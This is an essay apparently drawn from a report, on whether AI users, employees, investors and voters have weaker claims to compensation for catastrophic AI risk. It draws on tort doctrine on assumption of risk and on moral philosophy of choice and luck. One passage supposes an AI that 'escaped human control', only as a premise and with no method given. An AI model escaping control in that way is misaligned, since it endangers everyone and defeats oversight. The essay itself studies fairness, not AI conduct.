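# Voluntary assumption of AI risk by users, employees, investors and voters

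## The claim to compensation and the people who make it

Compensation for AI risk is the idea that people endangered by the development of advanced artificial intelligence should get something in return, even if the danger never harms them. The danger is catastrophic risk, the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers a large part or all of humanity. A compensation claim is a person's claim to payment for having lived under that risk.

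The small literature on compensation for AI risk mostly treats humanity as a single claimant, but people's involvement with AI varies widely. Some have never heard of it. Others pay for it every month, are paid to build it, own shares in the companies that sell it, or vote for politicians who promise more of it. Whether people in the second group have a weaker claim than the rest depends first on the grounds for compensation.

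### Exposure as the ground of the claim

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make the argument most explicitly in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They assume that superintelligence (AI far beyond human cognitive ability) is coming and ask what public policy should then look like. Developing it would create what they call a risk externality, a danger that a project places on people outside it. Every living human would face some risk of extinction, "whether or not they participate in or consent to the project". Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She bears her share of the risk, so fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

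Bostrom and colleagues generalise from the girl's case to a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the probability of harm that people bear from someone else's activity. They think this matters most where full payment after the harm is impossible, because the victim is dead or the person responsible has too little money or insurance. If payment has to wait for the harm in such cases, full payment never comes, and whoever imposed the risk avoids paying for it. They caution in a note that charging an activity for its bad side effects without crediting its good ones could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. AI developers could reasonably cite this caution, since their research also benefits people who never pay for it.

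Compensation looks like a second-best option for people who were never asked whether they accept the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. By contrast, Häggström points out, the head of an AI company has asked few or none of his eight billion fellow humans. He doubts, however, that individual informed consent can work on this scale. If everyone has a veto, almost no large project goes ahead, and if they don't, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. He proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is the central issue and the voters understand it, but he thinks nothing of the kind exists at present.

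Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that exposing people to a risk can itself be a wrong. They start from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being tested on their streets. One resident complained that the company had never asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test". On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, the company wrongs the residents, even when no car hits anyone, because it can impose a danger on them at its own discretion and they can do little to avoid or contest it. I think this gives people who haven't been harmed a basis for claiming compensation, but there is no obvious way to set the amount.

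### Paying before harm and paying after it

People exposed to a risk can be compensated ex post, for harm that has occurred, or ex ante, for bearing the risk, without waiting to see whether harm follows. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) compares the two through the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path and gets nothing from air travel. Jeb loses his left arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, so about ten of them will suffer something similar.

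Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. An ex post scheme pays $500,000 only to people whom debris hits. An ex ante scheme pays all ten million people fifty cents each, which is $500,000 times one in a million, and pays Jeb nothing further when he loses the arm. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million, and both are worth fifty cents to each person beforehand. Endörfer nevertheless thinks the ex ante scheme is callous. Nobody could decently tell Jeb after his injury that he has already had his fifty cents. Paying both sums does not answer this objection to a theory that considers only people's prospects, because a risk-neutral person would be just as content with a dollar in advance and nothing after an injury.

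There is a good case for paying someone after they lose an arm. Extinction would leave no claimant, payer or court, so people could only be paid beforehand, for bearing the risk. Insurance would not help, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as obvious that literally existential risks are commercially uninsurable. A smaller catastrophe might leave survivors and institutions able to pay them, and those survivors, like Jeb, would have a claim to more than their advance.

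Endörfer takes a stricter view of deaths that no money can make up for. If a practice is nearly certain to kill someone, and stopping it would burden others much less than a death would, it should normally stop. This view does not straightforwardly support prohibition as the response to extinction risk. Jeb's neighbours run separate risks, so debris will almost certainly hit somebody, whereas everyone shares a single 1% risk of extinction, which leaves a 99% chance that it kills nobody. A 1% chance of deaths is well short of the near-certainty in Endörfer's test, and below that threshold Endörfer accepts that even a theory focused on outcomes may give less weight to a harm the less likely it is. In any case, paying people for a risk does not make it permissible to impose it, and their claim to compensation arises if developers go ahead, whether or not they should have.

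### The size of the claim and the source of the money

The simplest way to price the exposure is the one behind Jeb's fifty cents:

compensation = probability of death × value placed on a life

*Extinction Bounties*, a website that puts prices on extinction risk, cites values of $13.7 million per life from the US Department of Transportation and $12.5 million from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and rounds down to $10 million. At that value, a 1% risk of extinction gives each person a claim of $100,000.

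The value placed on a life and the probability of death are both open to dispute. The agencies use their figures to judge regulations that change small risks, and a 1% chance of dying together with everyone one knows may be worse than multiplying the value of a life by 1% suggests. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits. At 10% the claim is $1 million, while at one in a million it is $10.

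Bostrom and colleagues would give the girl her share after the danger has passed, if things turn out well. This still counts as ex ante compensation, because she need not show that anything happened to her. But she collects only if she survives, so the sum must be larger to be worth the same in advance. At a 1% risk, a $100,000 claim rises to about $101,000 ($100,000 divided by 0.99), and at a 20% risk, a $2 million claim rises to $2.5 million.

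Paying $100,000 to each of 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion, roughly ten times the world's output in 2017. Nobody can pay that today. The obvious source is a windfall fund, a pool of very large AI profits set aside to be shared widely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed proposal in which AI firms commit in advance to give away part of any such profits. Under its illustrative schedule, a firm gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A firm that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060 would owe about $488 billion for that year, or about $60 for each person alive today.

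Bostrom and colleagues imagine a much richer world. If output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would give every person $40,000 a year, and a claim of $100,000 would take two and a half years to settle. There would then be much less reason to press the case against participants than when the fund yields $60 a head and every dollar paid to an AI engineer is a dollar less for the girl in Azerbaijan.

Existing proposals for funds to share AI wealth are mostly justified by something other than risk, and this affects who gets paid. O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about lost jobs, inequality and an unstable transition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, has suggested a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share, which comes close to what the risk argument requires. A 2026 bill in the US Congress would transfer half the equity of large AI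 companies to a public fund, according to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders, envisages annual payments to Americans, which would leave people in other countries bearing the risk without being paid. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends the plan partly as compensation for data and labour that companies took without consent. By that reasoning, people who have fed the models with their own writing have a stronger claim than people who have stayed away.

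### Participants and non-participants

From here on, a participant is someone who uses frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), works for a developer, invests in one or votes for pro-AI policies. A non-participant does none of these things but faces the same catastrophic risk. Many people participate in several ways. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may also hold its stock and write code with its model.

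Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) offer a useful way to sort the people who claim compensation. Any risk involves people who decide on it, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to it, and one person can hold more than one of these roles. In their example of a robotaxi, the company decides how the car drives, the passenger benefits and is exposed, and a pedestrian is only exposed. They think the passenger depends on the company without being at its mercy, because the passenger chose the ride and the company must answer to the passenger for it. The pedestrian made no such choice and can do little except campaign for a ban.

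Comparing AI users to a taxi's passengers and everyone else to pedestrians is imperfect, because a person can avoid the risk of riding in a taxi by declining the ride, but declining to use a chatbot does not reduce their risk of extinction. The people who run AI companies also bear this risk, which is unusual for an externality.

The groups still differ in their roles. Users benefit and are exposed, but decide little beyond their own use. Most employees are in a similar position with larger benefits, though a few decide what to train and when to release it. Investors stand to gain the most money. Someone with a pension fund has almost no say in what the company does, while some investors have a seat on the board. A voter has a tiny part in a very large decision and may gain nothing personally. The girl in Azerbaijan is exposed to the risk without benefiting from it or having any part in the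 decision.

No published work seems to address directly whether participants have a weaker claim to compensation for AI risk. In one of the nearest discussions, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. None of the five is based on risk, though they list the imposition of risk as a further argument that they leave undeveloped. Legal scholarship has concentrated on harm that has already happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), for example, describes substantial support for compensating victims of AI without proof of fault. Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, mentions AI users only to include them in an equal dividend for every citizen. Arguments for or against reducing participants' claims therefore have to come from older material on other risks, and applying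 them to AI is an inference.

Three grounds may weaken a participant's claim to compensation. The first is acceptance, where the participant knew of the danger and agreed to it. This is the basis of the legal defence called assumption of risk. The second is avoidable choice, where the participant could reasonably have avoided the risk but did not. The third is contribution, or complicity, where the participant knowingly helped to create the danger for others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that people who contribute more to a technology may deserve a larger return from it, so an engineer's work could weaken a claim for the risk while also supporting a claim to a bigger share of the gains.

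If one of these grounds holds, the participant might receive nothing, a smaller payment, or the full sum after non-participants have been paid. Paying nothing is hard to reconcile with the view of Bostrom and colleagues that everybody exposed to the risk should get some share, although they do not say that the shares must be equal. The effect of paying participants later depends on the size of the fund. At $40,000 a head each year, they would wait a few years at most for non-participants to receive their $100,000, but at $60 a head they would die before the money arrived.

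## When the law treats a person as having accepted a risk

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, lets defendants argue that the claimant knowingly accepted the risk. English lawyers call this defence *volenti non fit injuria* (no wrong is done to someone who consents), and American lawyers call it assumption of risk. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of American case law, a person who voluntarily assumes the risk of someone else's negligent or reckless conduct cannot recover damages for the resulting harm. If the same holds for AI, participants who understood the catastrophic risk and took part anyway may have given up some or all of their claim. But courts have narrowed the defence considerably since the nineteenth century, and it fits AI badly.

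### The elements of the defence

The claimant must be capable of consenting. In *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, Simons (2002) notes that courts rightly ignore the preferences of children who are drawn to something dangerous on a neighbour's land, even when the danger is what attracts them. An adult's capacity can also be in doubt if the choice is strange enough, as with a man who likes being hit by cars because he thinks it tones his body. Few AI users other than children would fail this requirement.

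The claimant must also have actually known about the particular risk, even if a sensible person would have known about it. In an example from the Restatement, a man recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. One person comes to watch, fully aware of the danger, while another approaches without noticing it, though a careful person would have. A rocket goes off at the wrong angle and injures them both. The spectator recovers nothing, but the passer-by still has a claim.

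Agreement to bear the risk is harder to identify, because a person can go ahead despite a danger without promising not to complain about it. Sugarman (1997), in *Assumption of Risk*, imagines consenting to the danger of a doctor's careless scalpel and says he could still sue her: "I assumed the physical risk, but not the financial risk." William Prosser, who oversaw the drafting of the Restatement, accepted the defence but similarly argued that a pedestrian who walks out into speeding traffic hasn't agreed that drivers may be careless, and is relying on them to take care. Courts have nevertheless often inferred agreement from conduct. Under the Restatement, a spectator who enters a baseball park tacitly agrees that the players need not protect him from the ball.

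Finally, the choice must be voluntary, which it isn't if the defendant's wrongdoing left the claimant no reasonable way to avoid harm or exercise a right. Suppose a landlord negligently lets a flat become highly flammable, and the tenant comes home to find it on fire with his child inside. If he runs in and is burned, courts that follow this rule say he didn't accept the risk voluntarily. Simons finds this intellectually dishonest, since the father plainly chose to go in, and would rather say that he recovers damages because he chose reasonably. Early courts, by contrast, often held that workers accepted a danger by staying in the job.

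The defendant has to prove all of this, usually to a jury. In *Peneschi v. National Steel Corp.*, a West Virginia case about a dangerous industrial activity, the majority held that a worker had assumed the risk because of a contract between his employer and the steel company. McGraw, dissenting, objected that the defence depends on what the worker himself understood and freely chose, which was for a jury to decide. McGraw seems right. An office worker whose employer installs an AI assistant has not accepted any risk just because the employer signed a contract.

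### Express, primary and secondary assumption of risk

The best-known American case is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929). Murphy broke his kneecap at Coney Island on the Flopper, a sloping, moving belt on which customers tried to keep their balance and usually fell. He won at trial, but Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reversed the verdict, writing that "the timorous may stay at home." Simons uses variations on the case to distinguish three doctrines that share a name.

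If Murphy had signed a valid agreement not to sue, he would have expressly assumed the risk, and the contract would settle the matter even if he had never thought about hurting his knee. In primary assumption of risk, the operator has done nothing wrong. The Flopper is meant to make people fall, and offering it to willing customers who can see what it does breaches no duty to them. Secondary assumption of risk requires a negligent defendant. It would arise if the belt malfunctioned and ran at twice its intended speed, the operator let people ride it anyway, and a customer who had noticed the speed stepped on.

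For a long time, it hardly mattered whether a court found that a claimant had assumed a risk or been careless, because the claimant got nothing either way. That changed with comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's damages in proportion to their share of the fault. Most American courts then merged secondary assumption of risk into the new rule, and the Restatement (Third) endorsed the merger in 2000.

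| | Claimant took the risk reasonably | Claimant took the risk unreasonably |
|---|---|---|
| Express | No recovery | No recovery |
| Primary | No recovery | No recovery |
| Secondary, traditional rule | No recovery | No recovery |
| Secondary, merged into comparative fault | Full recovery | Partial recovery |

Simons illustrates the merged rule with a New Jersey rink whose operator had made the ice too hard and slippery. A skater noticed this, carried on and fell. If he was an average skater, carrying on was probably unreasonable, and he recovers part of his loss. If he was unusually good and could reasonably expect to cope, he recovers all of it. A few courts have been willing to reduce damages even for people who took a risk reasonably, but Simons finds this hard to justify, because the reduction is based on comparing both sides' fault and these people were not at fault.

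Many AI participants would still receive the full amount under comparative fault, though it seems the obvious model for paying them a reduced sum. Under the merged rule, a participant's claim is reduced only if they acted unreasonably, not merely because they knew about the danger. Someone who uses a model to do their job faster, and whose subscription makes almost no difference to the risk, doesn't seem to have acted unreasonably.

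### Full preference and insistence on a relationship

Simons thinks the traditional defence compares too few options. The skater's decision to stay shows only that he preferred skating on dangerous ice to not skating. But the operator owed him a third option, skating on properly prepared ice, which he would almost certainly have liked best.

Some claimants prefer the dangerous option to the safe one that the defendant should have provided. Simons calls this full preference. His standard example is a passenger who urges the driver to speed and is hurt in the resulting crash. The passenger got what he wanted, so he can't fairly complain that the driver should have gone slower, whether or not he had a good reason to hurry.

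For AI, the comparison is between a model whose developer takes unreasonable risks with everyone's lives and one whose developer takes proper care. Most users would surely choose the second if the two were equally good, but opinions would divide if proper care meant waiting several years. A woman with a terminal illness might want new treatments so badly that she would rather developers skipped their safety tests. Like the passenger, she doesn't want a crash, but she wants the speed that makes one more likely. She would have fully preferred the risk, and on Simons's account her claim would fail despite her excellent reason. This result is uncomfortable, and it would follow from her attitude to speed even if she had never used a chatbot.

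Simons would also deny recovery to some people who insist on a relationship with the person who endangers them. For example, a motorist stranded on a deserted road in bad weather asks for a lift from a driver he knows to be drunk. He would much prefer a sober driver, so this is not full preference, and accepting the lift may be perfectly reasonable. Simons thinks the motorist should still lose his claim, because he asked for the lift and was the main person to benefit, and the driver was free to refuse. The answer is less clear if the drunk is a cab driver earning a fare. AI companies advertise for customers and charge them, so they are much more like the cab driver than the driver doing a favor.

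Simons considers it a close question whether courts should adopt even these narrow defences. It is hard to prove what somebody would have chosen if a safer option had existed, and courts might gradually expand a narrow rule back into the broad one.

### The case for abolition and Dorfman's reply

Other critics want to abolish the defence. Sugarman would have courts drop the phrase "assumption of risk" and ask directly whether the claimant signed a release, whether the defendant was at fault and whether the claimant was partly to blame. Critics in England add that people with little money or power run risks that others can refuse, so a defence based on their choices reinforces the inequality. In *Dann v Hamilton*, a 1939 English case, a woman accepted a lift from a man she knew had been drinking, when she could have taken a bus for twopence. The judge doubted whether the maxim applied to her.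 English law also stops businesses from using contract terms to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, so it would be odd if a customer could give up her right to sue by implication.

Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, defends the doctrine as common-sense morality. On his account, there are no grounds for complaint from a traveller who gets an upset stomach after seeking out the authentic food of a distant country, a voter who backs a talented but unreliable politician and finds the resulting immigration policy unjust, or sophisticated investors whose shares collapse. He thinks the doctrine rests on the claimant's own decision to face a known danger, which needn't be unreasonable, and not on any bargain with the person who created the risk. This also answers the charge that shared fault makes the doctrine redundant, because shared fault depends on how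 well people looked after themselves, not on which risks they chose.

Dorfman's examples, like this report, include voters and investors. His investors lose money that they would have kept by staying out of the market, whereas a shareholder in an AI company faces the same chance of extinction as a neighbour who owns no shares. Even if Dorfman is right that a one-sided choice is enough, it has to be a choice to face the danger in question, and people who buy shares are only choosing to risk losing money.

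### Abnormally dangerous activities

Negligence may be the wrong starting point for catastrophic risk. American courts impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for blasting and a few similar activities that remain very dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Henson argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that AI belongs in this category, partly because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for frontier models because it takes more account of their benefits to outsiders. He also thinks that liability after the fact is not enough by itself and that regulation in advance is urgently needed.

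Under section 523 of the Restatement (Second), assumption of risk completely defeats a strict liability claim. An official comment to the section, quoted in vLex's *Section 16.33 Assumption of Risk* (2016), describes a landowner who expressly agrees to blasting near his land, knowing that it is abnormally risky. If the blasting goes wrong, he recovers nothing. This is probably tort law's closest parallel to a participant knowingly agreeing to catastrophic risk, and it shows how much the law requires of such an agreement. The landowner knows who will do the blasting, where, and what it could damage, and he could have refused.

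Some courts have since softened the rule. In the Montana Supreme Court's *Matkovic v. Shell Oil Company* (1985), the family of a garage worker claimed that hydrogen sulphide from a truck carrying oil-well waste had killed him. The court held that assumption of risk was a defence but "not absolute". A jury must decide what percentage of the total cause to attribute to the claimant's acceptance of the risk, and reduce the damages by that percentage. A claimant who is more responsible than the defendant gets nothing. The Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, leaves the question open.

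The Restatement (Third) replaces the complete bar with a comparison of fault, but it keeps a rule that *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) calls a ghost of the old doctrine. Under section 24(a), strict liability does not protect people who suffer harm because they approached the danger "for the purpose of securing some benefit". For example, a rider who hires a horse with a tendency to bolt cannot rely on strict liability if it injures her. She can still sue for negligence, but that is a harder route to compensation.

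Section 24(a) seems to leave users' legal position unchanged, at least for catastrophic harm. An AI company might argue that its users are like the rider, since they come to it for a benefit, but the rule applies to harm that people suffer because they came close. The rider would have been safe at home, whereas an AI that escaped human control would endanger subscribers and non-subscribers alike. The section fits better where a person's own use of a model injures them.

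Developers could also argue that widespread use of AI exempts them from strict liability, which covers only activities that are not in common usage. The Restatement (Third) explains the exemption for driving on the ground that the many impose its risks "on each other". But training frontier models is not common, even if chatbots are by now. Ramakrishnan describes a field dominated by a handful of companies, which makes the catastrophic risk look much more like the risk from blasting than the risk from driving.

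### What users know about the risk

Stein (2022), in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a dilemma in applying the defence to new technology. Early adopters are usually keen, so it is easy to show that they acted voluntarily, but much harder to show that they knew the risks of something so new and complicated. Most injured AI users will get nothing if courts treat a general awareness that new technology can go wrong as sufficient knowledge, but if courts are stricter, almost no AI company will be able to use the defence, since few users have the background to understand what a system might do. Stein looks to informed consent in medicine for an approach between the two.

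Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues that the assumption-of-risk defence should not apply to AI harms, because many people are unaware of the dangers and because allowing it would bring back a harsh doctrine that courts have spent decades moving away from. Chamberlain accepts that companies may have other ways to limit their liability. The argument is strongest for ordinary users and weaker for a safety researcher at an AI company, who may know as much about the danger as anyone.

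Stein and Chamberlain mainly consider AI that injures particular people. The knowledge requirement is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because a user can know that experts have warned about extinction without knowing how likely it is, and the experts themselves disagree. Someone who dismissed the risk as one in a million has not obviously accepted a risk of 10%, just as a skater who accepts slightly slippery ice hasn't accepted a hole in it. But if acceptance required an accurate estimate, nobody could accept the risk, including the people who run the companies. It seems fairer to ask whether the participant took seriously a risk roughly as large as the one the fund uses to calculate payments.

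The defence is also awkward for a developer to raise, because to prove that an ordinary subscriber understood the risk of human extinction, the developer would have to show that the risk was real and widely understood. It would then have trouble telling everyone else that it could not have foreseen the danger.

### Which risk, and whose

Accepting one risk does not mean accepting others. In an example from Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, a passenger gets into a taxi that is visibly falling apart, and a wobbly tyre comes off. The passenger may have assumed the risk of that accident, but hardly the risk that the driver would rob him. Similarly, someone who relies on a chatbot for legal advice accepts that the advice may be wrong. Much more evidence is needed to show that they accepted a chance of everyone dying, and agreeing to the terms of service is poor evidence of that.

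Someone who agrees to accept a risk also releases only the person they made the agreement with. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, B accepts a lift from A, knowing that A is an incompetent driver. A collides with a car driven by C, who is also negligent. Where assumption of risk remains a complete defence, B can recover nothing from A. But because B's agreement was only with A, C must still pay, with some reduction for B's own negligence.

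A subscriber to one company's model is in B's position with respect to every other AI developer. Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the leading companies. Suppose, for illustration, that these five contribute equally to a 1% risk of extinction, and that each person's claim is worth $100,000. A user who knowingly and freely accepted the risk from one of them would lose at most $20,000 of that claim. This division is artificial, because the companies race one another and each affects how much care the others take. But consent to one company's risk should not count as consent to all of them just because their contributions are hard to separate. A user also cannot accept the risk on behalf of anyone else, so the girl in Azerbaijan keeps her whole claim whatever the subscribers have signed.

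### Claims for exposure alone

All of these rules grew out of lawsuits over actual injuries, and some of them do not apply to the claim here, which is for ex ante compensation. Primary assumption of risk defeats a claim by showing that the defendant breached no duty, but the Risk Compensation Principle of Bostrom and colleagues does not require a breach. Proof that a developer had behaved impeccably would therefore be a good defense to a negligence suit but not to this claim.

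Montana's percentages raise a different problem, which is that they are hard to apply to someone who has been exposed to a risk but not yet harmed. A jury can decide how much of a mechanic's death to attribute to his own choice, but exposure alone leaves no injury to apportion. The closest equivalent is the participant's contribution to the risk, which is tiny for most users. If a user's subscription supplied a millionth of the money behind a danger, a $100,000 claim would be reduced by ten cents.

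The most serious difficulty is that a person can accept a risk and still expect to be paid for it. In many American states, firefighters cannot sue a homeowner whose negligence started the fire that injured them. Simons reports that the usual justification is that they have already been compensated for facing such dangers. A fund that refused participants their advance payment because they had accepted the risk would be applying the firefighters' rule without the payment that made it fair. To give up a claim to payment for exposure, a person would have to agree to bear the risk unpaid or accept something else as the payment.

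Courts can also look closely at one claimant's state of mind, which a fund with billions of claimants cannot do. The fund could instead sort claimants into categories, as courts do with baseball spectators, who usually have no claim for a stray ball even if they had never seen a game and didn't know one might hit them. Categories would cost little to administer and give predictable results, but they would treat every user as though they had read the warnings about extinction. If the fund instead bore the burden of proof, as a defendant does in tort law, it would pay participants in full unless it could show what they knew and what they agreed to give up.

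## Whether anyone can accept a risk they cannot avoid

Cancelling an AI subscription barely changes a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. This makes it harder to argue that participants' claims should be reduced because they accepted the risk. A landowner who agrees to blasting next door could have kept the explosives away by refusing, but an AI user who refuses loses the AI and still faces the risk.

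### The risk with and without taking part

Suppose that a rock climb carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal fall. Anyone who stays at home has no chance of dying on it, so the climber's decision accounts for the whole risk. A fraction captures the comparison:

avoidable share = (risk if you take part − risk if you stay out) ÷ risk if you take part

For the climber, the avoidable share is 1. For an AI user, suppose that the risk of extinction is 1%, that one subscription supplies a millionth of the money behind it, as before, and that the danger shrinks in proportion to the money. Cancelling then lowers the user's risk from 1% to 0.999999%, so the avoidable share is one millionth. Even this is probably far too high, since a customer who pays $240 a year supplies a millionth of an industry's revenue only if the industry takes in $240 million a year.

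The user is in a similar position to Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path. If Jeb bought a plane ticket, he would take on the risk of dying in a plane crash, but the ticket would not make debris any more likely to hit him on his farm.

If all users cancelled their subscriptions at once, they could perhaps avoid most of the risk, because the companies would run short of money. But no single user has that option, and it would be strange to say that she accepted a danger because millions of strangers kept their subscriptions. Whether she wrongs other people by subscribing is a separate question about complicity.

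Some people can avoid more than a tiny share of the risk. If a chief scientist's resignation would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the scientist could avoid a tenth of their own exposure by resigning.

### Making a choice and having one

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) asks why people's assent to an outcome should help make it legitimate, and why it doesn't when they assent under hypnosis or after brainwashing. He has since used an example to compare two answers. You are rushing to finish a project when your computer requires you to install an update. You click "Agree" without reading the terms, and later wonder what would follow if they had assigned half your future income to Bill Gates.

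On the will-based account, people have a basic moral power to give up their rights by consenting, but they use it only if they know what they are consenting to and nobody coerces them. On this view, someone who didn't know what they were agreeing to has given up no rights and owes nothing under the agreement.

Scanlon agrees that you owe him nothing, but doubts that your state of mind is the fundamental reason. Suppose your gym is closing and writes that anything left in the lockers on 1 April will go to charity. You mean to collect your tennis racquet but forget. Although you never decided to give it up, the gym may give it away because you had a fair chance to collect it. Scanlon therefore prefers a value-of-choice account, which considers whether you had a choice under good enough conditions, even if you never consciously made one. People have reason to want outcomes to depend on their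 choices, often because this makes them more likely to get what they want and avoid what they don't. Scanlon's account also lets you keep your income, since nobody could reasonably expect you to realise that clicking would mean losing it.

The value-of-choice account fairly clearly implies that an AI developer can't defend exposing users to a risk of extinction by saying they chose to accept it. Users could choose whether to use a chatbot, but that choice gave them no opportunity to avoid the risk.

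The will-based account is more promising for developers, because a person can sincerely accept something that will happen anyway. A user could write to an AI company to say that she understands its work may kill her and waives any claim, and the account doesn't seem to require that her letter change the risk. But buying a subscription is not the same as writing that letter, and someone who has never used a chatbot could also write it. The account would separate people who waive their claims from people who don't, and there is no reason to expect the first group to be the participants. Scanlon also allows that when the stakes are high, only an explicit and conscious waiver may protect people well enough. His possible examples are marriage and giving away a great deal of property, and waiving a claim over one's own death surely belongs with them.

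### What a warning changes

Developers might reply that users have had plenty of warning. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, examines what a warning does to a person's claim, using an example adapted from Scanlon. Officials must move hazardous material out of a town. The dust will damage the lungs of people who go outside that day, but anyone who stays indoors will be safe. The officials can afford one of two campaigns:

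- A plain warning would reach everyone. It would also arouse the interest of one resident, Curious, who would go to look at the site and develop incurable emphysema.
- A vivid warning would persuade even Curious to stay at home. But the leaflets cost more, so the campaign would miss another resident, Walker, who would take his usual stroll and suffer equally severe harm.

Voorhoeve expects most people to choose the plain warning, because Curious could have avoided the harm and Walker could not. One explanation is what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture view, that people who knowingly pass up a reasonable way to avoid a harm cannot complain about it. Voorhoeve thinks this goes too far. He imagines that the officials could instead cover the material, so that exposure causes only a week's cough, but that the cost would leave Walker without a warning. On the Forfeiture view, they should leave the material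 uncovered, because Walker could complain about his cough and Curious could not complain about her emphysema. Voorhoeve would cover it. He thinks the warning weakens Curious's claim to protection but does not remove it, since the officials can foresee that somebody like her will give in to temptation.

Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, doubts that Curious has lost her complaint, partly because the warning prompted her to go to the site. Stemplowska compares the warning to a vaccine that protects everyone against a disease but gives 5% of recipients fatal suicidal thoughts. Those people would have a complaint even if nobody could have identified them beforehand.

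Voorhoeve and Stemplowska disagree about a town where staying indoors protects people from the dust. Suppose instead that the dust seeps into every house, so people breathe in the same amount wherever they are. Residents would then learn about the danger from the leaflet but have no way to avoid it, and Curious would have the same claim as a neighbour who stayed in. If standing at the site doubled her dose, the officials could say that half of it was avoidable, but they would still have to answer for the other half.

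Warnings about extinction from AI are like leaflets in the second town. They may lead people to campaign or to vote differently, but a user who ignores them is in no more danger than a non-user who takes them seriously. In a similar case, Stemplowska imagines herself in Pompeii the day before the eruption. Someone can offer her a horse, from which she will fall to her death, or shelter in a bath house, where the volcano will kill her. She sees no obvious reason why she would have less to complain about if her death reflected her own choice.

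### Gambles and bad luck

Political philosophers have debated similar cases in terms of luck. Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, which is how other risks turn out. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and a person hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. For Dworkin, a gamble is a risk that someone should have anticipated and could have declined. Many egalitarians argue that society should compensate people for bad brute luck but owes less, or nothing, to those whose gambles fail.

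Insurance can turn brute luck, which people don't choose, into option luck, which results from a gamble they chose to take. If everyone can buy insurance against blindness at a fair price, going without it is a gamble. Nobody can buy useful insurance against extinction or decline the risk, so dying that way would be brute luck for AI users and non-users alike.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objected that making people bear the results of their gambles is too harsh. In one of her examples, an uninsured driver carelessly causes a crash, and the ambulance crew leaves him to die at the roadside. *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice* (Hyams, 2019) discusses cases in which the person wasn't careless. A woman lives in a county where earthquakes are rare and could move, at great cost, to one where they are rarer still. She stays, and an earthquake destroys her home.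 A man keeps walking through a lightning storm when he could have lain down, and he is struck. Both could have reduced their risk, but it seems wrong to refuse them help for that reason. The usual reply to the harshness objection is that people are responsible only for risks they could reasonably have avoided.

This condition, reasonable avoidability, would protect AI users completely. But Hyams argues that nobody has justified it, and that without a justification it may just be a way to make the theory fit people's intuitions. He considers three attempted justifications.

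Hyams uses a type of case made famous by Harry Frankfurt to challenge the view that people are not responsible for an outcome unless they had a reasonable alternative. A man decides to do something for his own reasons, but somebody would have forced him to do it if he had been about to decide otherwise. He had no alternative, but many philosophers still hold him responsible because he did it on his own.

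Serena Olsaretti's test is whether a choice is voluntary. On her account, a choice isn't voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. Hyams objects that the woman in the earthquake zone may have been happy with her home. She would then have stayed voluntarily, and Olsaretti's test would make her bear the loss, which the condition was supposed to prevent.

Other philosophers argue that people have a claim to a reasonable option, and shouldn't bear the consequences of a choice they made without one. Hyams replies with an example from Richard Arneson, who imagines being determined not to take an umbrella to a picnic. If rain then spoils the picnic, he can't demand more compensation on the grounds that he had no umbrella to take, since he would have got wet anyway.

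If Hyams is right, either people are responsible for every risk they freely choose, however bad the alternatives were, or choices of this kind don't weaken claims at all. AI users keep their claims either way. This is obvious if such choices never weaken claims. If they always do, they weaken only claims for losses that result from the choice, and the user's exposure to extinction doesn't result from subscribing, apart from the avoidable millionth. Hyams treats causing an outcome as a separate requirement for being its author. Frankfurt's man meets that requirement because his own decision leads him to act, whereas a subscriber would have faced the same risk if she had never subscribed.

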